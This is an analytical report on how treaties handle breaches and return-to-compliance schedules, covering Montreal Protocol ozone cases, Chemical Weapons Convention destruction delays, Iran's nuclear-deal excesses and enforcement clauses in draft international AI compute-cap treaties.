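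Israel consumed only 0.47 ODP-tonnes in 2025. This is more likely because its importers had bought enough in 2024 to cover later needs than because its emergency import order expired, since the order stayed in force until 28 October 2025. Over 2024 and 2025 together, Israel consumed 4.80 ODP-tonnes, when about 3.25 were allowed. Its most useful commitment to the Committee was to retire the defence sector's old HCFC cooling equipment by the end of 2027, which would reduce the amount of gas it needs in another emergency.

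### Nine years too many

Saint Vincent's first proposal would have brought it back within its HFC limit in 2034, with some supporting policies following in 2035. The government gave credible reasons. The country's baseline came from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic and the 2021 eruption of the La Soufrière volcano had depressed the economy. Rebuilding then added new hotels, clinics and a port, all with cooling equipment. A quick survey found many HFC machines that would last until 2035, and a small island pays more for each replacement.

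None of this made the baseline wrong, so the country could not ask for a correction. In 2023 the parties had adopted a decision to address the pandemic's effect on some countries' baselines, and the Committee deferred neighbouring Saint Lucia's case under it. Saint Vincent was found in breach. Many Committee members thought Saint Vincent's proposed schedule was too long, and one suggested ending it in 2029.

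The revised plan returns the country to its limit in 2027, two years earlier than that. Saint Vincent's import restrictions were already keeping it within the limit while it was asking for nine more years, but the Committee learned this only from data that arrived in February 2026. The government had greatly underestimated how fast imports could fall, though the shortages that followed confirmed some of its worries.

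Kazakhstan's plan, which followed HCFC breaches in 2015 and 2016, runs from 2017 to 2030, longer than the plan the Committee refused. By 2025, however, its ceiling was the same as the treaty's, zero apart from a few permitted uses. In the later years the plan only keeps Kazakhstan under closer watch than other parties. The parties seem to accept this long supervision, although they object when a country stays above the treaty's limits for a long time.

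Kazakhstan kept to its ceiling in 2024, reporting 0.25 tonnes. As of July 2026 it had not reported its 2025 figures, which were due on 30 September. The Committee had asked for them by mid-September so that it could review them at its next meeting. It had needed to make the same request the year before.

Libya remained under review for a decade. In 2015 it agreed to ban the purchase of air conditioners that contain HCFCs and to consider banning their import. In 2025 the Committee was still asking how many ministries were applying the ban and what equipment was in stock. Libya replied that state institutions held no stockpiles and that the environment ministry had issued no new import licences since a ministerial decision that year. Inspectors in Tripoli, Benghazi and Misurata had found very few such units on sale, mainly because the alternatives were cheaper, so price had probably limited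 sales more than the ban had. Libya was no longer on the Committee's agenda in July 2026. The only older plan that agenda listed as still running was Kazakhstan's.

### The Kigali meeting and the next plans

The Committee sent its draft decisions on Saint Vincent and Israel to the Meeting of the Parties, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The parties adopted 22 decisions there, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They had accepted all of the Committee's drafts the year before and have rarely departed from its advice, so both plans very probably took effect as drafted.

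The parties failed to agree on better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, and postponed the subject until 2027. These controls might have shown where North Korea's imports came from.

They did settle the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029, at $695 million, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The group's estimate may be high, since it campaigns for faster cuts, but the budget is 28 per cent smaller than the previous three-year budget, a record $965 million, just as many countries are starting to reduce HFCs.

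Saint Vincent's plan relies on Fund money, but the funding proposal was not due to go to the Fund's Executive Committee until December 2026, a month after the Kigali meeting. The 2027 limit applies even if the money has not arrived.

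## How often the ozone plans have worked

The record of earlier plans would be the best guide to whether Saint Vincent's new plan will succeed, but nobody seems to have published a success rate. Victor wrote his assessment in 1996, before the first dated benchmarks. In 2025 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reviewed cases from July 2015 to October 2024 for the Implementation Committee. The review's section on plans of action explains how they stall but doesn't give the number that succeeded.

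Trade suspensions are a poor guide to how often the plans have failed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions on individual parties includes more than seventy parties, and the others have suspended trade with only one of them, North Korea, which would suggest a failure rate below 2 per cent. But many of these decisions had nothing to do with plans, such as those on late data or the difficulties of new members. The parties also tend not to punish failed plans. Russia, for example, missed its benchmarks in 1999 and 2000 and received a commendation two years later.

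### Twenty countries from 2003

Following one group of countries is more informative. In 2003 the Meeting of the Parties adopted a block of twenty decisions, each on a different country, from Albania to Viet Nam. At most seventeen of the decisions recorded a plan, because Armenia was within its limits, Saint Vincent's plan came a year later and Viet Nam had not yet agreed to one. The table sorts the countries by what the parties decided about them afterwards, up to the end of 2025. The Secretariat publishes the list of decisions but not this count.

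| Later decisions | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Albania, Bolivia, Botswana, Cameroon, Maldives, Namibia, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, Uganda, Viet Nam | 10 |
| One follow-up in 2004 | Nepal | 1 |
| A revised plan only | Honduras, Uruguay | 2 |
| A new breach or suspected breach | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guatemala, Libya, Saint Vincent | 7 |

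Ideally one would sort the plans by whether the country returned on time, returned late, needed a revised plan or never returned. The decisions settle only part of this:

- **On time:** Albania, which promised to return by 2006 and reported consumption below the treaty limit from 2003.
- **Late:** unknown. For up to thirteen of the plans, the decisions do not distinguish a late return from a punctual one.
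- **Revised plan:** Guatemala, Honduras and Uruguay, all for methyl bromide.
- **Not returned:** apparently none. By October 2025 the Committee was following only three plans, and all three were later ones for HCFCs.

A country may have missed deadlines even if the parties took no later decision about it. Albania missed its 2004 deadline for import licences, and the parties took no decision about that. Finding out which countries returned to compliance on time would require comparing each country's yearly figures with its ceilings for each gas.

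At least three of at most seventeen plans, or more than one in six, therefore needed a second schedule. Seven of the twenty countries also had new compliance problems later, mostly with other gases or later limits. Armenia had trouble with methyl bromide, the Congo with two solvents and Saint Vincent, two decades later, with HFCs. Bosnia's case is harder to excuse, because it exceeded its CFC limits in 2007 and 2008, years after the parties had first dealt with its case.

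### Five countries in ten years

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat counted only five parties that the other parties had declared in breach of production or consumption limits during its ten-year review period. The parties had told it not to name anyone, but the list of decisions contains exactly five candidates: Bosnia and Libya in 2015, Guatemala in 2016, Kazakhstan in 2017 and North Korea in 2020. All five had been through the procedure before, and three were in the 2003 group.

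The plans have had mixed results. According to UNEP, the Committee congratulated Libya in July 2025 on returning to compliance, almost ten years after the parties had recorded its plan. Kazakhstan kept to its ceiling in 2024, the latest year it has reported. The parties have taken no further decision on a breach by Bosnia or Guatemala. North Korea is the one clear failure, and its case fits the Secretariat's description of how plans stall. When a government stops sending updates or answering letters, the Committee has nothing to discuss, and the breach can continue.

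The ozone plans' record of one failure in five is close to Kyoto's, where six of seven plans resolved the case. However, Kyoto's plans corrected emissions inventories rather than cutting emissions, and both samples are too small for a meaningful percentage.

The number of cases is now rising, because most developing countries' first HFC limit took effect in 2024. Besides North Korea, the 2025 Meeting found four countries in breach, almost as many as in the previous ten years. By July 2026, when only 113 parties had reported their 2025 data, the Ozone Secretariat had found eight that appeared to exceed that year's limits. Three of them had since corrected their figures.

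### What a closed case proves

A country returns to compliance when its reported figure falls below its limit, which can happen without any cut in its use of the gas. Corrected data or revised baselines eliminated half of the sixteen suspected excesses for 2024. Such corrections can be honest, as Zambia's seems to have been, but they mean that some closed cases reflect only better record-keeping.

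Revised baselines matter most here. In July 2025 the Committee backed new HFC figures for seven countries, all of them higher. Nigeria's average reported consumption for 2020 to 2022 rose from about 9.5 million to 19.3 million CO2-equivalent tonnes, and Nigeria had supplied invoices for the whole change. Tuvalu could not do the same, because its importers kept few records and one had gone out of business, and the Committee accepted a letter in which the government said it was confident in its survey.

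Customs records can also miss most of the trade. Armenia did not monitor trade with Russia, Kazakhstan and the other countries in its customs territory. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an Armenian representative told the Committee that about 90 per cent of the country's purchases had gone through two online marketplaces based in Russia. A country in that position could report imports well under its ceiling while unrecorded gas arrived by post.

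Licensing systems are supposed to catch such imports. The Secretariat reviewed 100 of them in 2025. According to an account of the review by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, only 25 were fully electronic and connected to customs clearance, and only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which is mandatory under the treaty (*Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, 2025). Governments have to tell the Secretariat that they run a licensing system, but they don't have to show how it works.

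Many parties also report their data late. For 2023, 35 of the 198 parties missed the September deadline, the most in the nine years the Secretariat tabulated. The Committee's review can come up to two years after a suspected breach, and by then the country may have returned to compliance for reasons unrelated to any plan.

Even perfect data would not show that the plans caused the returns to compliance, because most plans coincided with money from the Multilateral Fund and cheaper substitutes. Some plans also set ceilings as loose as Albania's first one, so they would count as successes whatever the government did.

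Countries with plans usually report getting back within their limits, and outright failure is rare among those that keep answering letters. This record doesn't show whether the plans caused the improvement. A fair test would compare countries that narrowly exceeded a limit with countries that narrowly met it, to see whether consumption fell faster in the group that received plans. Nobody seems to have done this.

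### The CFC-11 increase that nobody reported

These counts omit the largest known failure of the ozone limits since 2010, which involved CFC-11. This was for decades the standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Developing countries' limit for it fell to zero in 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, so emissions continue after production ends, but they should decline.

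Scientists can work out global CFC-11 emissions without asking any government, because the gas breaks down at a known rate of roughly 2 per cent a year. If the air holds 100 units, 98 should remain a year later. If 99 remain, 1 unit was emitted during the year.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half since 2012. The team estimated mid-decade emissions at about 67,000 tonnes a year, some 13,000 more than the average before 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The team thought new production was a more likely cause of the rise than the demolition of old buildings. The measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia, but the stations were too far away for the team to identify a country.

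That July, investigators from the campaign group reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had told them they used CFC-11 in their foam. The banned gas was cheaper than the legal alternatives and easy to buy. This was strong evidence of a market, but it couldn't show its size.

A second team estimated the size of the emissions in May 2019. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in southern Japan, which are close enough to record a spike when the wind carries polluted air from the Chinese mainland. They combined the spikes with weather models to calculate where the gas had come from and how much had been emitted. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

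This accounted for roughly half of the global increase, and perhaps more. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest. Few stations measure the air over India, Africa, South America or the parts of China outside the range of the two stations, so it could have come from any of these places.

The extra emissions were nearly as large as Russia's consumption of banned substances in 1996, and almost 190 times Albania's consumption in its worst year. Production must have been larger, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. The treaty's technical advisers estimated that 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year would have been needed to explain the emissions. Much of that gas will leak out over the coming decades.

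China's government inspected foam makers and chemical plants, seized illegal CFC-11 and closed the production sites it found. The Meeting of the Parties asked its scientific and technical panels for reports in 2018 and discussed the matter again in 2019. By then emissions were falling. Measurements published in 2021 showed that by 2019, global and eastern Chinese emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

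### Why the procedure missed it

China reported no excess, so the Secretariat had nothing to question, but any other government could have complained and attached the scientific papers as supporting information. The parties adopted no decision finding China in breach over CFC-11. The only decision on China in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list dates from 2005 and concerns a possible excess of other CFCs.

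The Committee has also interpreted its task narrowly. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, it considers production only when a government reports an amount over the limit. The parties have never defined illegal production or treated it as a compliance issue, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat says the same of most illegal trade. One argument for this approach is that a government whose companies break its own laws differs from one that permits the excess, and may not know about it.

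But the treaty requires each party to ensure that its production stays within the limit. Read plainly, this includes production by illegal factories, because it does the same damage to the ozone layer. The narrow reading also gives governments a reason not to look for such factories. A ministry that finds an unlicensed plant and reports its output may put its country in breach, but if it finds nothing, the country's record stays clean.

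It is unclear what a return-to-compliance plan could have added. Its benchmarks would have needed a starting figure that China accepted, and the limit was already zero. Eastern China's emissions returned to their earlier level about a year after the first scientific report, which is less time than the parties usually take to accept a plan. Publicity and Chinese law enforcement seem to have brought emissions down, but how much each contributed is unknown.

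The episode casts some doubt on the success counts, but less for small countries than one might expect. A country without chemical plants could hide imports, but it has no production to hide. Atmospheric measurements could not check such a country's figures, because a margin of error of several thousand tonnes is too large to show whether Albania used 35 tonnes or 70. For most countries with plans, the government's own figures are the only evidence.

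### Reforms since 2018

The CFC-11 findings started a debate about gaps in the non-compliance procedure and ways of dealing with illegal production and trade. The Secretariat wrote a paper on these issues in 2019, and the parties have discussed them since 2020, including at a workshop in Bangkok in 2023. Their decisions so far have mostly asked governments to share information about smuggling and prepared for more measuring stations.

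New monitoring stations are the most direct response to what went wrong. By July 2026 the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and another $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running, according to the Ozone Secretariat. More stations would make it easier to tell which region an unexpected emission comes from. But the Implementation Committee would still have no set way to respond, because no step in its procedure begins with an atmospheric measurement.

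On 2 November 2025, just before their yearly Meeting in Nairobi, the parties met informally to discuss the treaty's implementation. The programme covered licensing, illegal trade, data reporting and help for weaker administrations, but did not list the non-compliance procedure. The Committee's president was to present the Secretariat's ten-year review at the informal meeting. Other Committee members had suggested a checklist of features for licensing systems and more attention to online sales. One member noted that countries' difficulties often show up first in their reports to the Multilateral Fund, and asked whether the Fund could alert the Committee early.

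The Secretariat's review contained a similar idea, that the Committee could act on early warnings. A government may tell the Committee in advance that it expects to miss a limit, as Russia did in 1994, but in recent years the Committee has waited to see whether a breach occurred. Acting on the warnings could get help to governments sooner and would give them more reason to be open about their problems. The reform would cost little and need no new treaty text.

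In July 2025 the Committee agreed to treat all data marked "provisional" as final. Some governments had been using the label, which made it impossible to establish whether they had complied and could let them change a baseline without going through the Committee.

The Environmental Investigation Agency wants much more. It notes that the Committee has ten members, while most comparable treaty bodies have at least fifteen, and that it meets behind closed doors. No independent experts verify the data, as they did under Kyoto. The group also complains that the Committee ignores problems common to many countries, though the ten-year review has partly answered that charge. Its proposals include:

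- a definition of illegal production, use and trade, so that the Committee can deal with them
- a rule that an exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before each shipment
- compulsory, detailed reports on chemicals made as raw material for other products, which the limits exempt

By the group's figures, factories made 222,190 tonnes of CFCs in 2023, of which 99.7 per cent was legal raw material. If 6 per cent of that material were diverted to other uses, the amount would match the extra CFC-11 emissions of the last decade. The parties know little about what happens to the rest, because they do not require detailed reports on it.

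Governments have resisted outside supervision of this kind before. During the talks on the Kigali Amendment, several warned that rules on the details of licensing systems would interfere with national law-making. In 2002 a group of parties proposed a stronger non-compliance procedure but withdrew the proposal for lack of consensus. The parties had promised in 1998 to review the procedure by the end of 2003 but had not done so by October 2025. The measures on licensing and illegal trade that they postponed in Kigali in 2026 would not have changed the procedure.

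## Dated schedules in arms control, 1997 to 2025

By the time the ozone committee reviews an excess, the country has usually sold or used much of the gas. In arms control the excess is often still there, in bunkers or storage tanks, and the other parties have to decide how long they can tolerate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme have dealt with this problem through a schedule or a quick correction. A draft AI treaty later borrowed clauses from the Convention.

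### Benchmarks written into the treaty

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and those that owned stocks when the treaty began had ten years to destroy them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's body in The Hague, check the work. The treaty itself sets benchmarks for the most dangerous weapons, Category 1, which include sarin, VX and mustard gas. The OPCW's *Declarations*, part of the annex on verification, requires members to destroy 1 per cent of the stock within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten.

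Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014). Based on its declaration, Russia had to destroy a total of 400 tonnes by April 2000, 8,000 by April 2002 and 18,000 by April 2004, which left 22,000 tonnes for the last three years.

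Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that expected to miss an intermediate destruction deadline could request an extension at least 180 days ahead. It had to give its reasons and show how it would still meet the next deadline, which did not move. It could also request more time to finish destroying its weapons, but not beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect. An extension kept the state in compliance but brought much of the supervision of a return-to-compliance plan. The state had to submit a detailed plan for the extra years and report every 90 days to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, which could set further conditions.

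In December 2006 the members set final destruction deadlines of the end of 2008 for South Korea and 28 April 2009 for India, and both countries finished early. They gave Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, the last date the treaty allowed, in the OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006) and *Request by the United States of America* (2006). Russia's deadline for destroying 45 per cent of its stockpile had moved from April 2004 to 31 December 2009.

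This left Russia 28 months to destroy the other 55 per cent, so it needed to destroy about 9,400 tonnes a year. In 2011 it destroyed a little over 4,000. The United States had told the other members in its own request that it did not expect to meet the date it was asking for. It presumably asked for that date because the treaty allowed nothing later.

### The plans of 2011

The OPCW reported that by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its Category 1 chemical weapons, Russia 60 per cent and Libya 54 per cent. All three were going to miss the April 2012 deadline. The penalties article of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend a state's rights or take a grave case to the United Nations, but the Executive Council did not think that article workable here. The Convention also had no procedure like the Montreal Protocol's for agreeing on how a state would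 return to compliance. Asada, who took part in the last year and a half of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of one and suspects that the negotiators thought the rules on extensions already covered late destruction.

The members therefore improvised. In December 2011, five months before the deadline, they adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which would apply to any of the three that missed it. Each would have to:

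- submit a plan with a completion date and the approximate quantities it would destroy each year at each plant
- report on its progress at every regular session of the Council, and once a year to all members
- invite the Council's chairperson, the OPCW's director-general and a delegation to visit its plants and meet officials
- go on paying for the destruction and for the inspectors

The director-general would write his own progress reports from what the inspectors saw, an independent source that Montreal's Implementation Committee lacks. In other respects the arrangement was weaker than a Montreal plan. Each state chose its own completion date, and the Council only had to consider and note it, whereas the Implementation Committee sent Saint Vincent's schedule back. The members attached no penalty to a missed date. They also recorded no breach, and wrote that the delay had nothing to do with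 the three states' commitment to the treaty.

Iran objected and wanted the members to recognise the non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a very short time limit.

The completion dates turned out as follows.

| Country | Declared stock | Planned completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | December 2015 | September 2017 |
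| Libya | About 1,400 tonnes, mostly less dangerous chemicals | December 2016 | By January 2018, the last of it in Germany |

The United States finished by the date in its own plan, but eleven years after the treaty's deadline. Russia finished twenty-one months after its planned date, and the other members did nothing about the delay. All three plans ended with the weapons gone, but only one was completed on schedule.

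### Why the other members accepted the delay

Few governments doubted that the three states meant to finish. The owners had together destroyed almost three-quarters of all declared stocks. According to CBW Events, which follows these negotiations, most governments attributed the overruns to technical and economic causes. Russia relied partly on foreign money, under a wider programme for which the G8 countries had promised to raise up to $20 billion. The United States cited the difficulty of destroying its stock safely and cleanly, and the treaty gives the highest priority to protecting people and the environment. In Libya, a heating unit broke down in February 2011. Civil war followed, and UN sanctions blocked the import of parts. The Security Council partly lifted the sanctions that September, and destruction resumed in 2013.

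Penalties would also have been awkward to impose on the treaty's two strongest military powers, and suspending their rights probably would not have made the incinerators run faster.

The members could be patient mainly because they knew where the weapons were. Each owner had declared the location of every storage site, with coordinates and an inventory, and could move weapons out only to destroy them. Inspectors counted the stocks, could use seals and tags to detect any removal, and could return at 48 hours' notice to examine items they chose. The owner could maintain its shells but not replace the chemical or the casing, so the stock could only get older. A government could still have expelled the inspectors and used its weapons, but not without the other members knowing.

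Destroying nerve agent under inspection was also permanent, whereas a country that meets its ozone ceiling one year can exceed it the next. Each year of the delay therefore left the members with less agent to destroy.

This reassurance covered only what a state had declared. In November 2011 and February 2012, Libya's new government declared chemical weapons that the previous government had hidden for years while OPCW inspectors were checking the rest.

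The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave Syria much less time than Russia. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the Executive Council ordered it to eliminate its whole programme by the middle of 2014. Most of the chemicals were shipped abroad for destruction. The deadline was shorter partly because Syria's stock was far smaller, but the Council was also dealing with a government that many members believed had just used the weapons. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW spent the following decade asking about the gaps.

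### Iran's heavy water

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Despite its name, the agreement set new limits and was not a plan for returning to existing ones. Iran accepted caps on its nuclear material and equipment in exchange for an end to most sanctions.

One limit allowed Iran to keep up to 130 tonnes of heavy water, which certain reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium for weapons. On 17 February 2016, a month after the limits took effect, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measured 130.9 tonnes. Within a week Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad, SBS reported.

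The second excess is better documented. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) puts the stock at 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. A week later the agency's director-general, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with the head of Iran's nuclear organisation. Iran kept producing, and on 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. The next day Iran announced that it would send 5 tonnes abroad, and three days later it added 6 more. Inspectors sealed the 11 tonnes, Iran shipped them on 19 November, and the agency checked the quantity at its destination on 6 December, according to the IAEA's follow-up report of December 2016.

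Iran shipped out 11 tonnes of heavy water eleven days after exceeding the limit, which is less time than a government has to answer a single letter under the Montreal procedure. This was quick partly because nobody had to negotiate the remedy. In January 2016 the Joint Commission (2016), the body in which the parties supervised the agreement, had approved a plan for sending any surplus out of the country. The shipment was over a hundred times the excess and equal to about eight months' output at the plant's nominal capacity.

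Iran's excess heavy water was harmless while it lasted. Iran had told the IAEA about its stock and let inspectors measure it. The Arak reactor, for which Iran had wanted the heavy water, could not run because Iran had removed the core vessel and made the vessel unusable before the limits took effect. According to Trend's *Iran plans to ship out excess heavy water noted in watchdog report* (2016), an American spokesman stressed that Iran had made no effort to hide the surplus.

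The Institute for Science and International Security argued in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* that Iran had no excuse, since it could have diluted the surplus in the nearest river. The institute also disputed the remedy, which was to send 11 tonnes to Oman. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* still counted those tonnes as Iran's, for a total of 135.2 tonnes. This objection has some force. Inspectors had confirmed that the material had left Iran, but a surplus stored abroad is easier to bring back than one that a buyer has used.

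Iran's stock of enriched uranium came close to its limit in the same period. The cap was 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That is enough for power-station fuel, while weapons need about 90 per cent. According to *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit* (Murphy, 2017), the reported stock dropped to 101.7 kilograms in February 2017 because 99.9 kilograms stuck in the pipes of a plant at Isfahan was considered unrecoverable and no longer counted. With that uranium included, Iran would have been about a kilogram under the cap. Like some of the revised ozone baselines, the change created room under the limit without a cut in production.

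### The deliberate breach

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop its commitments in stages, about sixty days apart, unless the remaining parties made up for the lost trade. This was in effect a dated schedule for leaving compliance. In July Iran exceeded the cap on its enriched uranium stockpile and then the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site.

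That November Iran's heavy water again passed 130 tonnes, and Iran again reported this to the IAEA. *Iran accumulates slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water* (2019), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, described it as another step in scaling back the country's commitments. The quantity was nearly the same as in 2016, and inspectors were again monitoring it, but Iran was now using the excess to put pressure on the other parties and no longer had a reason to remove it.

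In January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the Iran nuclear agreement's dispute process. It allowed up to fifteen days for each stage, first among officials and then among ministers, unless all parties agreed to more time. They extended it almost at once, and the process never concluded. The Europeans objected to Iran's uranium stock, but the main cause of the dispute was American sanctions. The United States had left the agreement, and the Europeans could not restore Iran's oil sales.

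From April 2021, negotiators in Vienna worked on something much closer to a return-to-compliance plan, in which Iran would give up its excess material in steps as the United States lifted sanctions. The talks had failed by the autumn of 2022. By then Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, stopped giving inspectors the extra access it had accepted in 2015, and removed IAEA cameras. By mid-2025 the agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium.

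The agreement did have one strong penalty. If a party notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A single government with a veto could therefore bring the sanctions back, whereas Montreal's members had to agree before they could suspend trade with North Korea. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set all its provisions, including this one, to lapse ten years after the agreement took effect, on 18 October 2025. The three European governments sent their notice on 28 August 2025, 51 days before that date. The sanctions returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the uranium cap, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

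### Uranium can leave, knowledge cannot

During those six years, inspectors and analysts came to distinguish two effects of the breach. Iran could undo the first, its buildup of enriched uranium and centrifuges. It could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad, as it had shipped most of its stock to Russia in December 2015. Inspectors could weigh what left and store surplus centrifuges under seal, as they had in 2016.

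The second effect was what Iran learned from research. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms, and the model Iran mainly used, the IR-1, enriches slowly and breaks often. The 2015 agreement allowed only limited work on better models, and in 2016 the IAEA confirmed that this work was not adding to Iran's uranium stock. After September 2019 Iran ran the newer models in linked groups with uranium, and learned how to build them and keep them running. European governments called these gains irreversible. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that military force could not undo what Iran knew.

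Iran's experience with newer centrifuges meant that a return to the 2015 limits would restrain it less than before. American officials had chosen those limits so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If a newer centrifuge does the work of five IR-1s, Iran could match the output of its 5,060 permitted IR-1s with about 1,000 new machines, in a building a fifth of the size that would be easier to hide. Even if Iran returned to the 2015 quantities, it would need less than a year if it broke the agreement again, because its engineers would be repeating work they had already done.

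Russian and American chemists still knew how to make sarin after their countries had destroyed their last shells under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they had known how for decades before the treaty, and its members had accounted for that when they agreed to it. When destruction ran late, the remaining weapons only got older. Iran's engineers, by contrast, learned something in each month that Iran was outside the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Even if Iran had kept perfectly to a schedule for returning to those limits, the other parties would have ended up in a worse position than the one they had bargained for.

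## What draft AI treaties do about a breach, 2023 to 2026

People who draft AI treaties expect a breach to do lasting damage, as Iran's centrifuge research did, because a state that trains a forbidden model keeps it. Most remedies in these drafts therefore aim to stop a violating state within days. The drafts are private proposals, and no government has signed one.

Four proposals show how much the remedies differ. Miotti (2023), of the AI company Conjecture, wrote a short treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation RAND, described ways of checking compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "pause button" built partly into the chips in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues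 (November 2025) published the most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

| Proposal | Limit | First response | Most severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No AI system above 10^24 FLOP | The state halts the run itself | None listed |
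| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on large-scale AI | Request for an explanation | Clusters switched off, partial penalties |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A FLOP cap | Chips stop automatically | Seizure of chips, fines |
| Scher and colleagues | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Explanation within 5 days | Military action |

### Limits that two powers would police

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse or demand changes. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, but nobody could train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored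 facility.

The draft caps the computing power used to train a model as a substitute for limiting what the model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training. The cap is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about three times the cap, and by the middle of 2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

Under Article II of the draft, AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A university that miscounted its FLOP would therefore start under the same suspicion as a secret government laboratory. The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee instead asks why a country exceeded its limit and uses the answer to shape the country's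 action plan.

### Thirty-six hours, then five days

Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to provide clarification. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. That state can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and foreign officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles that leave it.

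If the Council finds a violation, it can, for example, order closer monitoring of the state's AI work, put new limits on that work, or make the state give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend the "Protective Actions" in Article XII.

Article XI contains no dated schedule for a return to compliance and sets no deadlines after the fifth day. The Council could still improvise a plan, because it may ask the coalition's technical staff to "recommend resolution measures", and these could include dated steps. The Montreal Protocol's plans of action also developed under a procedure that doesn't mention them.

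Scher and colleagues adapted Article XI of their draft from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a clarification. They cut this to five days because of "how quickly digital developments can propagate", and they think even that may be too long. They also hope a procedure "measured in hours and days" is quick enough to make a government wait for a ruling when it believes a rival is close to superintelligence and might otherwise attack. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likewise presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict by giving states workable alternatives.

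Even these deadlines are slow for the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could reach the cap in a little over a day, which is before the government concerned would have to acknowledge a question. The draft therefore relies mainly on inspectors already at the site, and Article XI deals with whatever they miss.

### Protective Actions

Article XII lets a state act on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. The state may do what is "necessary and proportionate" to prevent this. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or attack AI hardware with military force. It must publicly explain its purpose and state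 the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

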